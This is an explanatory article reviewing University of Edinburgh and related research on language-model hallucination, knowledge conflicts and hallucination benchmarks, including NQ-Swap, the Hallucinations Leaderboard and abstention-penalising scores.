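# University of Edinburgh research on hallucination and knowledge conflicts in language models

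## Hallucination, knowledge conflict and the researchers at Edinburgh

A hallucination is an output from a language model that is false about the world or unsupported by the text supplied to the model. A knowledge conflict arises when the text in a prompt supports one answer to a question and the model's training supports another. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have studied hallucination since at least 2020, first in translation systems and later in large language models, where knowledge conflicts became a main concern. They have compared error rates across many models, looked for signs of conflict in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and tried to change which source the model follows. Most of the experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024, whose weights anyone can download, and newer models have since scored higher.

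### One question, two answers

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" A model receives the question with a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, and it answers Germany. When the researchers replace Germany with Taiwan in the passage and ask again, the model still answers Germany.

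That answer is true, but the passage contradicts it. Had the model answered Taiwan, it would have repeated the passage correctly and told the user something false. Factuality is an output's agreement with facts about the world. Faithfulness is its agreement with the supplied text or instructions, whether or not that text is true. The word hallucination covers failures of both kinds, so it can apply to Germany, which is unfaithful, or to Taiwan, which is not factual. A careful human reader would probably point out that the passage looks wrong, but the usual scoring doesn't account for this because it only checks the output for the words of the expected answer.

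A model can also give an answer that matches neither the passage nor the facts. "El Pollo Loco" means "the crazy chicken", but one of the altered passages gave its meaning as "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall without any text to draw on, and it is named for the parameters, or weights, that store it. Contextual knowledge is the information in the prompt, such as a passage that a search program has fetched. To find out what a model has in its weights, experimenters ask the question without a passage and record the answer. Grounding means basing an answer on an identifiable source. The answer "Taiwan" would have a source in the altered passage, while "Germany" has none, so a grounded answer can still be false. Honesty, by contrast, concerns whether a model asserts what it represents as true, and an honest model can be wrong.

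In earlier work on text generation, hallucination meant content that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Researchers separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. The survey instead divides the errors of large language models into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness, and Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) use the same division in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*. In their examples, a model fails on factuality when it names Charles Lindbergh as the first person on the moon, and on faithfulness when its summary contradicts the article. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, start from a looser definition, "information which is incorrect or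 inappropriate, presented as fact", but count only cases where a model affirms that one sentence follows from another when it does not. Hallucination figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

### How NQ-Swap is built

The altered passages became a standard test called NQ-Swap. It is built from Natural Questions, a collection of real, anonymised Google queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page on which annotators have marked an answer. Longpre and colleagues' software keeps the questions whose answer is a named entity of one of five types: person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, chosen at random from the dataset. This turns a question, answer and passage (q, a, c) into (q, a′, c′), leaving the question unchanged.

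Matching the type keeps most of the text readable but does not keep it plausible. In another of their examples, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. Human graders who checked a sample of 80 to 100 passages accepted 84% of the substitutions as grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. When they marked the answer to the question in each passage, they chose the expected one in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. Some of any model's errors on the test may therefore come from the passages. Researchers continued to use the test after the first models tested on it were obsolete. *CoCoA* (2025), a paper on decoding, uses a version with 4,000 questions.

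To measure how strongly a model leans on memory, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage. After the swap they counted the share of original answers, p_o, and of substitute answers, p_s, and defined a memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times in a hundred, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25, because it excludes the other answers. For one model that the researchers had trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in the training set. On familiar material, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

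Those systems date from 2021 and were trained only for this task, and the result does not generally carry over to later models. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which large language models tended to rely on the passage rather than on what they had learned in training.

Hong and colleagues use NQ-Swap to test faithfulness, so they count only the substitute answer as correct, and a model scores well by repeating falsehoods. Rewarding a model for following the passage makes sense when the passage is newer than the training data, for example after a change of government, but not when someone has planted misinformation in it. A high score is evidence that a model uses the text it is given, but not that it would detect false information there.

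### Text against memory, and other conflicts

The Germany and Taiwan example is a context-memory conflict, in which text in the prompt disagrees with the model's memory. *Task Matters* (2025) credits the usual classification to a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, which names two other kinds. In one, passages in the same prompt disagree, perhaps because one of them is out of date. In the other, the model's memory conflicts with itself, which *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as divergent answers to the same query when it is worded differently.

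Most of the Edinburgh work, like most research elsewhere, concerns conflicts between the text in a prompt and the model's memory. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) links this focus to the rise of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Conflicts within the model's memory have received much less attention, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) names only two notable studies of them.

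The multimodal benchmark paper also points out that most datasets of conflicts are synthetic, made either by swapping entities, as in NQ-Swap, or by having a language model write contradictions. This affects what the experiments can show, because real sources that disagree usually come with dates, authors and reasons that a reader can weigh. A passage in which Germany has been replaced with Taiwan provides little of this information.

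### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it writes them one at a time. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. If the logit of "Taiwan" exceeds that of "Germany" by 2, then Taiwan is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Many of the experiments use greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token, appending it to the text and repeating the step. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, write the probability of a whole answer y, for a question x and a set of retrieved passages R, as a product over these steps:

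P(y | x, R) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, R)

Each factor depends on the question, the passages and the part of the answer already written, so a wrong first token can make the rest of the answer wrong too.

Between the incoming tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B, a Meta model that appears in several of the Edinburgh papers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the layers modify in turn. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, describe this as a series of additions. A layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP), and each adds its output to the vector. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer l is

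h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l comes from the attention block and m_l from the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream. At the last position of the prompt, its final state produces the logits for the first token of the answer. Researchers who want to predict whether a model will answer Germany or Taiwan therefore examine that position.

The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and these heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. The word "Taiwan", partway through the passage, can affect the answer only if heads carry information about it to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Studies that Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) cite in *DeCoRe* suggest that factual recall may take place there. Use of the text and recall from memory do not divide cleanly between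 heads and feed-forward blocks, however. As Gema and colleagues note, disabling heads may also disturb recall, because the content of the question has to reach the position where the answer begins.

### From translation to language models

The earlier Edinburgh work dealt with machine translation, where the supplied text is the sentence to translate. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on legal, religious and technical texts and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged 33% to 35% of these translations to be hallucinations (fluent or partly fluent English unrelated to the source), compared with 1% to 2% for medical text. One system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". It translated a sentence about not listening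 to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias contributes to hallucination. During training, the system predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it relies on its own output, so an early mistake can lead it away from the source. Minimum Risk Training, which avoids this mismatch, cut the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% in one comparison and from 33% to 26% in another. Exposure bias thus explains some of the hallucinations, but most remained.

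Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, directly measured how much translation systems rely on the source sentence. Their method divides the credit for each predicted token between the source sentence and the translation so far, in shares that add up to one. When they started the translation with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even if they used only a single token. Systems trained on more data relied more on the source. The parallel with NQ-Swap is only partial, because these experiments test the source against the system's own preceding words, whereas NQ-Swap tests a passage against stored facts.

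### The groups, their partners and their funders

Pasquale Minervini, Lecturer in Natural Language Processing (University of Edinburgh, 2024), heads the group behind most of the later papers. Its members include Aryo Gema, Yu Zhao, Giwon Hong, Xiaotang Du and Rohit Saxena. Mark Steedman's group, with Nick McKenna, Tianyi Li and Liang Cheng, ran controlled tests of inference. Laura Perez-Beltrachini and Mirella Lapata worked on predicting when a model will answer wrongly, and Perez-Beltrachini also helped design and write the leaderboard paper. She, Lapata and Minervini belong to the Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation in the School of Informatics.

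Few of these papers came from Edinburgh alone. The leaderboard had co-authors at Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), Together AI, University College London and Peking University. Zhao and colleagues wrote their steering paper with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Sapienza University of Rome, University College London and Miniml.AI, a company Minervini lists as a second affiliation. Gema did the work for *DeCoRe* during an internship at the drug company AstraZeneca.

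Much of the funding for this research is public. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, supported Zhao, Du and Gema through doctoral training centres, and the institute's PhD programme supported Hong. Minervini had funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Edinburgh Laboratory for Integrated Artificial Intelligence, along with a grant from Cisco and a donation from Accenture. The Edinburgh International Data Facility provided computing. The university's record of *The hallucinations leaderboard* (2024) links that paper to TEAMER, a research council project on machine reasoning that Lapata leads and that runs until March 2027.

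Steedman's group drew on the European Research Council project SEMANTAX and on the university's Huawei laboratory. It worked with Mohammad Javad Hosseini of Google Research and Mark Johnson of Macquarie University. PaLM, one of the three main models in that study, is Google's. McKenna and colleagues published their code and the outputs of the other two, LLaMA and GPT-3.5, so outsiders can check those results more easily than PaLM's.

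## Comparing many models: the Hallucinations Leaderboard

Edinburgh's broadest comparison of models is the Hallucinations Leaderboard, a public web page where anyone could submit an open model and see how it scored. Minervini and Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face built the first version. In the 2024 paper about it, Hong and colleagues analysed 20 models on 15 tasks. The models they name have between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. They left out closed models such as GPT-4 because of the cost.

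### Fifteen tasks and two scores

The leaderboard uses the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software from the research group EleutherAI, to give every model the same prompts and score the outputs. None of the models receives extra training for the tasks. Some prompts begin with a few solved examples, known as shots, that show the expected form of an answer.

| Score | Task | What the model has to do | Metric | Shots |
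|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Natural Questions | Answer real Google queries from memory | Exact match | 8 |
| Factuality | TriviaQA | Answer quiz questions from memory | Exact match | 8 |
| Factuality | PopQA | Answer questions about obscure people and things from memory | Exact match | 8 |
| Factuality | TruthfulQA | Pick the true answers to questions that invite a misconception | Accuracy | 6 |
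| Factuality | FEVER | Label a claim as supported or refuted | Accuracy | 8 |
| Factuality | True-False | Label a statement as true or false | Accuracy | 8 |
| Faithfulness | XSum | Summarise a BBC article in one sentence | ROUGE-L | 0 |
| Faithfulness | CNN/DM | Summarise a news article in several sentences | ROUGE-L | 0 |
| Faithfulness | RACE | Choose among four answers about a passage from an English exam | Accuracy | 0 |
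| Faithfulness | SQuAD 2.0 | Answer from a Wikipedia passage, or recognise that it holds no answer | Exact match | 4 |
| Faithfulness | NQ-Swap | Give the substituted answer from an altered passage | Exact match | 4 |
| Faithfulness | MemoTrap | Complete a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way, as instructed | Accuracy | 0 |
| Faithfulness | IFEval | Carry out several precise instructions at once | Accuracy | 0 |
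| Faithfulness | FaithDial | Judge whether a reply in a conversation is a hallucination, given some background knowledge | Accuracy | 8 |
| Faithfulness | HaluEval | Judge whether an answer is a hallucination, given a short text | Accuracy | 0 |

Exact match is the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word, and accuracy here is the share of correct choices. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. In one MemoTrap item, the model must complete a quote so that it ends in the word "heavy", given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it chooses "heavy" over "fonder".

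The factuality score is the plain average of the first six results, and the faithfulness score is the plain average of the other nine. Two of those nine, MemoTrap and IFEval, give the model no source text to misreport. They count towards faithfulness because the definition of faithfulness includes following instructions, so a model can raise its faithfulness score without getting better at sticking to a source text.

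The published settings conflict in places. For FEVER, the body of the paper gives 16 shots, but the table of settings gives 8. Hong and colleagues' launch post describes two-shot prompts for the summarization tasks and RACE, while the paper uses zero-shot prompts for these. Results on the web page may therefore differ from those in the paper, even for the same model.

### Judging and producing

Hong and colleagues found that the models were better at judging whether a statement was factual or faithful than at producing factual or faithful text. Meta's Llama-2 models showed this most clearly. They did relatively well on FEVER, FaithDial and True-False, which only require the model to label a given sentence, but quite poorly at answering questions from memory. Hong and colleagues connect this gap with earlier evidence that models represent truth internally better than they express it.

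Part of the gap comes from the scoring, though. FEVER, FaithDial and True-False each offer two labels, so random guessing would get about half of them right. On Natural Questions, a guess will almost never match the reference answer. An accuracy of 60% on True-False is therefore weak, while an exact match of 30% on Natural Questions reflects a good deal of knowledge. The paper shows these scores in one heatmap without subtracting what guessing would produce.

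### Families and sizes

To see which models behaved alike, the researchers rescaled the results of each task and used a clustering algorithm to group models with similar results. Models from the same family (Llama-2, GPT-Neo or Bloom) tended to cluster together, whether or not they had been tuned to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues attribute this to shared architectures and training data. The launch post reported three preliminary clusters. One contained models built on Mistral-7B and another contained models built on Llama-2, but the third held mostly small models from several families. This suggests that size also matters, at least for small models.

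The paper also compares models of different sizes within four families. In three of them, factuality rose more with size than faithfulness did. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, factuality rose from 40.12 to 44.49 and faithfulness from 37.94 to 39.75. Between the smallest and largest Bloom models, factuality rose by 5.6 points and faithfulness by 4.1. For GPT-Neo, the gains were 4.9 and 2.2. The chat versions of Llama-2 were the exception, gaining 2.1 points on factuality and 3.6 on faithfulness.

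Some of the answers illustrate such a gain. When asked which Indian state lies in the centre of the country, the smallest Bloom model answered "India", the middle one answered "Rajasthan", a state but the wrong one, and the largest correctly answered "Madhya Pradesh". When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, Llama-2-7B predicted seven years of bad luck, while Llama-2-13B answered that the glass would break.

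Hong and colleagues suggest that larger models accumulate more parametric knowledge and so depend less on the context. That would explain why the smallest models do well on MemoTrap. In the launch post, Bloom-560M was among the best on the task, apparently because larger models have memorised the famous quotations in it. But the overall faithfulness score rose with size in every model family, and it should have fallen if larger models generally relied less on the context.

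It is also doubtful that size helps factuality more than faithfulness. Across all the models in the paper's two tables of averages, faithfulness ranges from 32.08 to 43.88, a spread of less than 12 points, while factuality ranges from 25.04 to 57.41, a spread of more than 32. A two-point gain is therefore relatively larger for faithfulness. As a share of each score's range, faithfulness improved more than factuality in all four model families, though only slightly more for Llama-2 (15% against 14%). This adjustment is rough because the ranges depend on which models are in the tables, but comparing raw points relies on an equally arbitrary choice of scale.

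### Instruction tuning

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses to produce the kind of model that people chat with. The paper compares seven tuned models with their base models.

| Base model | Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.94 → 38.69 | 40.12 → 42.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 37.94 → 37.13 | 40.12 → 51.42 |
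| Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 39.75 → 42.32 | 44.49 → 44.60 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.62 → 43.26 | 55.41 → 50.74 |
| Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | 38.62 → 36.14 | 55.41 → 55.11 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes-2.5 | 38.62 → 43.88 | 55.41 → 57.41 |
| Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 32.81 → 33.61 | 41.74 → 38.90 |

Faithfulness rose in five of the seven comparisons and factuality in four. Hong and colleagues write that the tuned models achieve higher faithfulness than their base models, without exception, but their table shows two exceptions, Vicuna and Zephyr. Omitting Zephyr is partly excusable, because the paper classes it separately as a model tuned on human preferences. But the paper lists Vicuna as an instruction-tuned model, and it scored 0.8 points lower on faithfulness than its base model.

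The paper also suggests a trade-off, in which tuning makes a model follow its input more closely but doesn't make it more accurate, and sometimes makes it less accurate. Mistral-7B-Instruct fits this pattern, with faithfulness up 4.6 points and factuality down 4.7, and Falcon-7B-Instruct fits it with smaller changes. The other five models do not. Three improved on both scores, Zephyr declined on both, and Vicuna gained 11.3 points of factuality while losing a little faithfulness. Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat both started from Llama-2-7B, so the nine-point difference in their factuality must come from how their developers tuned them. Because two tunings of the same model can differ this much, seven comparisons can't establish what tuning does in general.

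The researchers also broke down Mistral's results by task group. The gain in faithfulness came mainly from instruction following and summarisation, and the loss in factuality mainly from question answering and hallucination detection. Mistral-7B-Instruct's better score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, is unsurprising because instruction tuning is more or less designed to improve that skill.

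Averaging can also hide a loss on one task behind a gain on another. In an appendix, the researchers reworded the prompts for two tasks to see how much the wording mattered. Llama-2-7B answered 27% of Natural Questions correctly and its chat version 23%, so tuning seems to have reduced its recall. On TruthfulQA, the chat version scored higher, 45% to 39%. Both tasks count towards factuality, and the average shows only an improvement.

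Rewording the prompts changed scores little, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point on TruthfulQA and well under that on Natural Questions. However, the test covered only two tasks and two models, with five versions of one prompt and three of the other. The average scores also have no error bars. A one-point change on a single factuality task moves the average factuality score by a sixth of a point, which is more than the gap in that score between Llama-2-13B and its chat version.

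### What the metrics reward

ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The launch post gives an example of an unfaithful summary, in which a model changes the date of a conflict from October 2023 to October 2006. Suppose the reference summary is "The conflict began in October 2023" and the model writes "The conflict began in October 2006". Five of the six words match, so the score is 10/12, or 0.83. "Fighting broke out last autumn" would score zero, although it could well be true to the article. The metric compares the model's summary only with the reference summary, so it can't detect whether the article supports it.

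In the early results, GPT-JT-6B had one of the best ROUGE scores on CNN/DM, but it more or less copied out the opening sentences of each article. Copying is faithful, but it is hardly evidence that a model can summarise without inventing things. Llama-2-13B tended to stop after a single token, perhaps because the articles were too long for it, so its low score reflected a technical failure rather than a tendency to hallucinate.

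The group also tried FactKB, a more direct measure of the problem, which is a trained model that estimates whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. On CNN/DM, every model scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on FactKB, although the ROUGE-L scores were low. On XSum, Llama-2-7B scored 80.75 and its chat version only 47.64, a drop of 33 points, while the tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon gained 18 and 28. Hong and colleagues left FactKB out of the main results because it rated Llama-2-13B below the smaller Llama-2-7B, which did not fit their other findings. The published figures show this on XSum, but on CNN/DM the larger model is ahead by 96.32 to 89.77. Disagreement with an expected trend is a weak reason to drop a metric, especially when its replacement measures something other than factual consistency. Two summarisation tasks make up two ninths of the faithfulness score,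 and with FactKB in place of ROUGE-L the apparent benefit of tuning Llama-2 might have disappeared.

NQ-Swap counts the false answer as correct, so it can conflict with the factuality score. In the paper's example, the question is who voices Max in *A Goofy Movie*, and the altered passage replaces Jason Marsden with Hugh S. Johnson. Llama-2-7B answered "Jason Marsden", which is true but counts as a failure. The questions come from Natural Questions, which counts towards factuality, so a model that always recalls Jason Marsden gains on factuality and loses on faithfulness. Some of the trade-off between the two scores therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

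The chat version answered "Hugh S", which the paper treats as correct. According to the launch post, the software stops reading answers to questions of this kind at the first full stop, comma or line break, which probably explains the missing surname. A word-for-word comparison with "Hugh S. Johnson" would have marked the answer wrong. The same rule affected Natural Questions, where Llama-2-13B often produced only one token with 8 solved examples in the prompt. With 64 examples and no change in its knowledge, it became the best model on the task, at 34% exact match.

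In the launch post, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca came first on SelfCheckGPT, a test of self-consistency, because its answers were all empty and therefore identical. The paper's scores do not include this test. Each model writes the same Wikipedia-style passage six times, once by taking the most likely tokens and five times with some randomness. A second model then checks whether the other five versions support each sentence of the first. The idea is that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up.

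These faults are understandable in a project that ran thousands of outputs through general-purpose software, and the group found and published several of them. Because of these faults, a difference of two or three points between models on the leaderboard means little. The larger patterns, such as the similarity between models in the same family, are more reliable because they are based on many tasks.

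The leaderboard appears to be out of service. Hugging Face listed it as running in January 2025, but its *hallucinations-leaderboard* page showed a runtime error in March 2026. It is unclear whether anyone has repaired it since. The paper's results only cover models up to 2023, so newer models require other measurements.

### Using a model as the judge

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise short passages, and a trained detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares each summary with its passage. Checking against the source avoids the main weakness of ROUGE-L, but the results depend on how good the detector is.

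Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, set out to measure that. Several of them work at Vectara, so they were testing their employer's product along with its rivals. They ran five detectors, including HHEM and two GPT models that acted as judges, on summaries by ten models from the leaderboard. They kept the passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked the suspect words in each summary. Removing garbled passages left 660 summaries of 66 passages.

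On this material the best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on summaries with hallucinations and its accuracy on those without, so guessing gives 50%. Vectara's HHEM-2.1 reached 55.68% and its free version 51.37%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below chance, at 44.91%.

Low scores were to be expected, since when two detectors disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong. But GPT-4-Turbo and several other detectors that were not used to choose the summaries scored hardly any better. FaithBench deliberately leaves out the obvious cases, so the result does not imply that Vectara's leaderboard is wrong half the time. Bao and colleagues put the detectors' accuracy on easier benchmarks somewhere below 80%. FaithBench's human labels rank the ten models in much the same order as Vectara's leaderboard, with the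 same three at the top. A detector that misjudges individual summaries can still rank models reasonably well if its errors affect all the models similarly.

The human labels are somewhat unreliable. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed their differences. On the clear cases it reached 0.748, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to use the label "questionable".

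Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues call an addition benign if the passage does not contain it but a reader would accept it as true or sensible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made many such additions. Its rate of unwanted hallucinations was 49%, the fourth lowest of the ten models. With questionable and benign cases included, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh place. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, at 39%, followed by GPT-3.5-Turbo at 44%. With at most 66 summaries per model, the gap between them is about three summaries. These rates apply only to passages chosen for their difficulty.

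*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, Vectara's response to the weakness of detectors. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of human-labelled hallucinations before it assesses a new output. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with a late-2024 version of GPT-4o at 15.85%. GPT-4o's rate here differs from its 39% on FaithBench largely because of the choice of passages. Vectara has also replaced the data behind its original leaderboard with a larger and harder set, so its older and newer rates are not comparable either.

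### Credit for not answering

Most of the Edinburgh leaderboard gives a model no credit for declining to answer. Bloom's middle-sized model received zero for answering "Rajasthan", and would also have received zero for "I don't know". On the three tasks that test recall, a wrong answer scores the same as declining, and the two-way judgement tasks have no option to decline. SQuAD 2.0 is the exception, since some of its questions have no answer in the passage and a model earns credit for recognising them. In the early results, mGPT did this best, but a different model did best on the answerable questions. That is unsurprising, because a model that declined every question would get full marks on the unanswerable ones.

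Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring helps hallucination persist. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing raises the model's expected score however small p is. Students have the same reason to answer every question in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

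The remedy they propose is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points and declining costs nothing, an answer is worth p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to state the threshold in the instructions so that models can act on it. They want this change in mainstream benchmarks as well as in hallucination tests, because a separate test would do little if many others still rewarded guessing.

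The argument doesn't show how much hallucination these incentives cause. A base model that no one has tuned for any benchmark also makes things up. The argument also assumes that a model has a usable estimate of p, which is an empirical question. The criticism of leaderboards doesn't depend on either point, because a score that treats a confident error and an admission of ignorance alike can't show which of the two a model tends to produce.

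HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two. It generates new short questions from Wikipedia for each test so that models cannot have memorised them. It reports how often a model declines to answer and how often its answers are wrong. Another part tests models with questions about things that do not exist, such as invented animals and medicines, which they should decline to answer.

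### Scores in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests commercial and open models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that penalizes wrong answers. Models must answer questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities from memory. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it, and a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November, all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

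By about September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 44, according to Artificial Analysis. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and had added new ones. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised version, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Most models score lower on the new questions, so the rise from 44 to 54 if anything understates the improvement at the top. Models did no better on public questions than on private ones (the mean difference across 86 models was 0.2 points), so they are unlikely to have simply learned the public answers.

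These scores don't distinguish between two quite different ways of doing well. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined far more often. Fable 5.1 would come out ahead if there were no penalty for errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once the penalty is a little over half a point per wrong answer. The benchmark deducts a full point. A user who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while one who can't should probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

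A comparison of two successive Anthropic models shows how gains and losses can offset each other. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 raised accuracy to 67.2%, from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Of the questions it did not get right, however, it answered 72.6% wrongly, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor. For Fable 5.1 the arithmetic is

67.2 − 0.726 × 32.8 ≈ 43.4

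and for Fable 5 it is

65.4 − 0.636 × 34.6 ≈ 43.4

The newer model knew a little more and guessed more often, and by this measure the two were equally reliable.

The figure of 72.6% is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, and it is easy to misread. It does not mean that nearly three quarters of the model's answers were false. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined:

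hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

HalluLens divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50% by the first definition and 25% by HalluLens's, and 20% of all its responses are false, so a hallucination rate means little without its denominator.

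Under the first definition, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves. If the model in this example learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it now has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. It makes no more errors than before, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67%. A very weak model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question. On the September version of the board, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. In November, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which was not among the three best models by net score.

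The net score is therefore the better guide. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination, as the company defines it, a weight of 5%. Under those weights, the model that learned ten new answers would gain one point for accuracy but lose about 0.8 for its higher hallucination rate. An index built on the net score would avoid this offsetting loss.

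AA-Omniscience supplies no text with its questions, so its results measure factuality and abstention. A model that scores well on it might still ignore a passage or add unsupported claims to a summary. The FaithJudge figures cover this kind of error, but only for models from 2024 and 2025. None of these leaderboards shows what a model does when a passage contradicts what it learned in training, which NQ-Swap is meant to test.

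## Controlled tests of whether models follow the text or their memory

A low leaderboard score can have many causes. Controlled tests narrow them down by changing one part of the input, keeping the rest the same and recording how the answers change. NQ-Swap does this with questions and passages. McKenna and colleagues used a simpler task, in which the text is a single sentence and the model decides whether a second sentence follows from it.

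### Premises, conclusions and two shortcuts

A premise entails a conclusion when anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the conclusion. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse does not hold, because a company can come to own something without buying it. McKenna and colleagues took their items from Levy/Holt, a collection of sentence pairs that name the same two things and differ only in the predicate, the words that relate them. They used the 1,784 test pairs in which the entailment runs in one direction only, and half of these are true entailments. Knowledge of the world should not matter, because the meanings of "buy" and "own" determine the answer whichever companies the sentences name.

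The main models were LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model four solved examples with short explanations, then had it choose entailment, neutral or contradiction. They counted the last two as "no entailment". Without the solved examples, LLaMA and PaLM performed close to chance.

McKenna and colleagues suspected that the models relied on two shortcuts. One, attestation bias, is a tendency to affirm an entailment because the conclusion is familiar from training, regardless of the premise. Outsiders cannot search the training data of PaLM or GPT-3.5, so the researchers gave each model the conclusion alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. "Attested" therefore describes the model's answer about a sentence, which is only indirect evidence that the sentence occurred in its training data.

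Relative frequency bias is a tendency to affirm an entailment when the premise's predicate is rarer in ordinary text than the conclusion's. This shortcut often gives the right answer because specific claims often entail general ones, and specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, sprinting entails running, and "sprint" is rarer than "run". McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in texts from 1950 to 2019. They excluded pairs whose predicates were about equally common, which made up a third of the total.

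### A random premise

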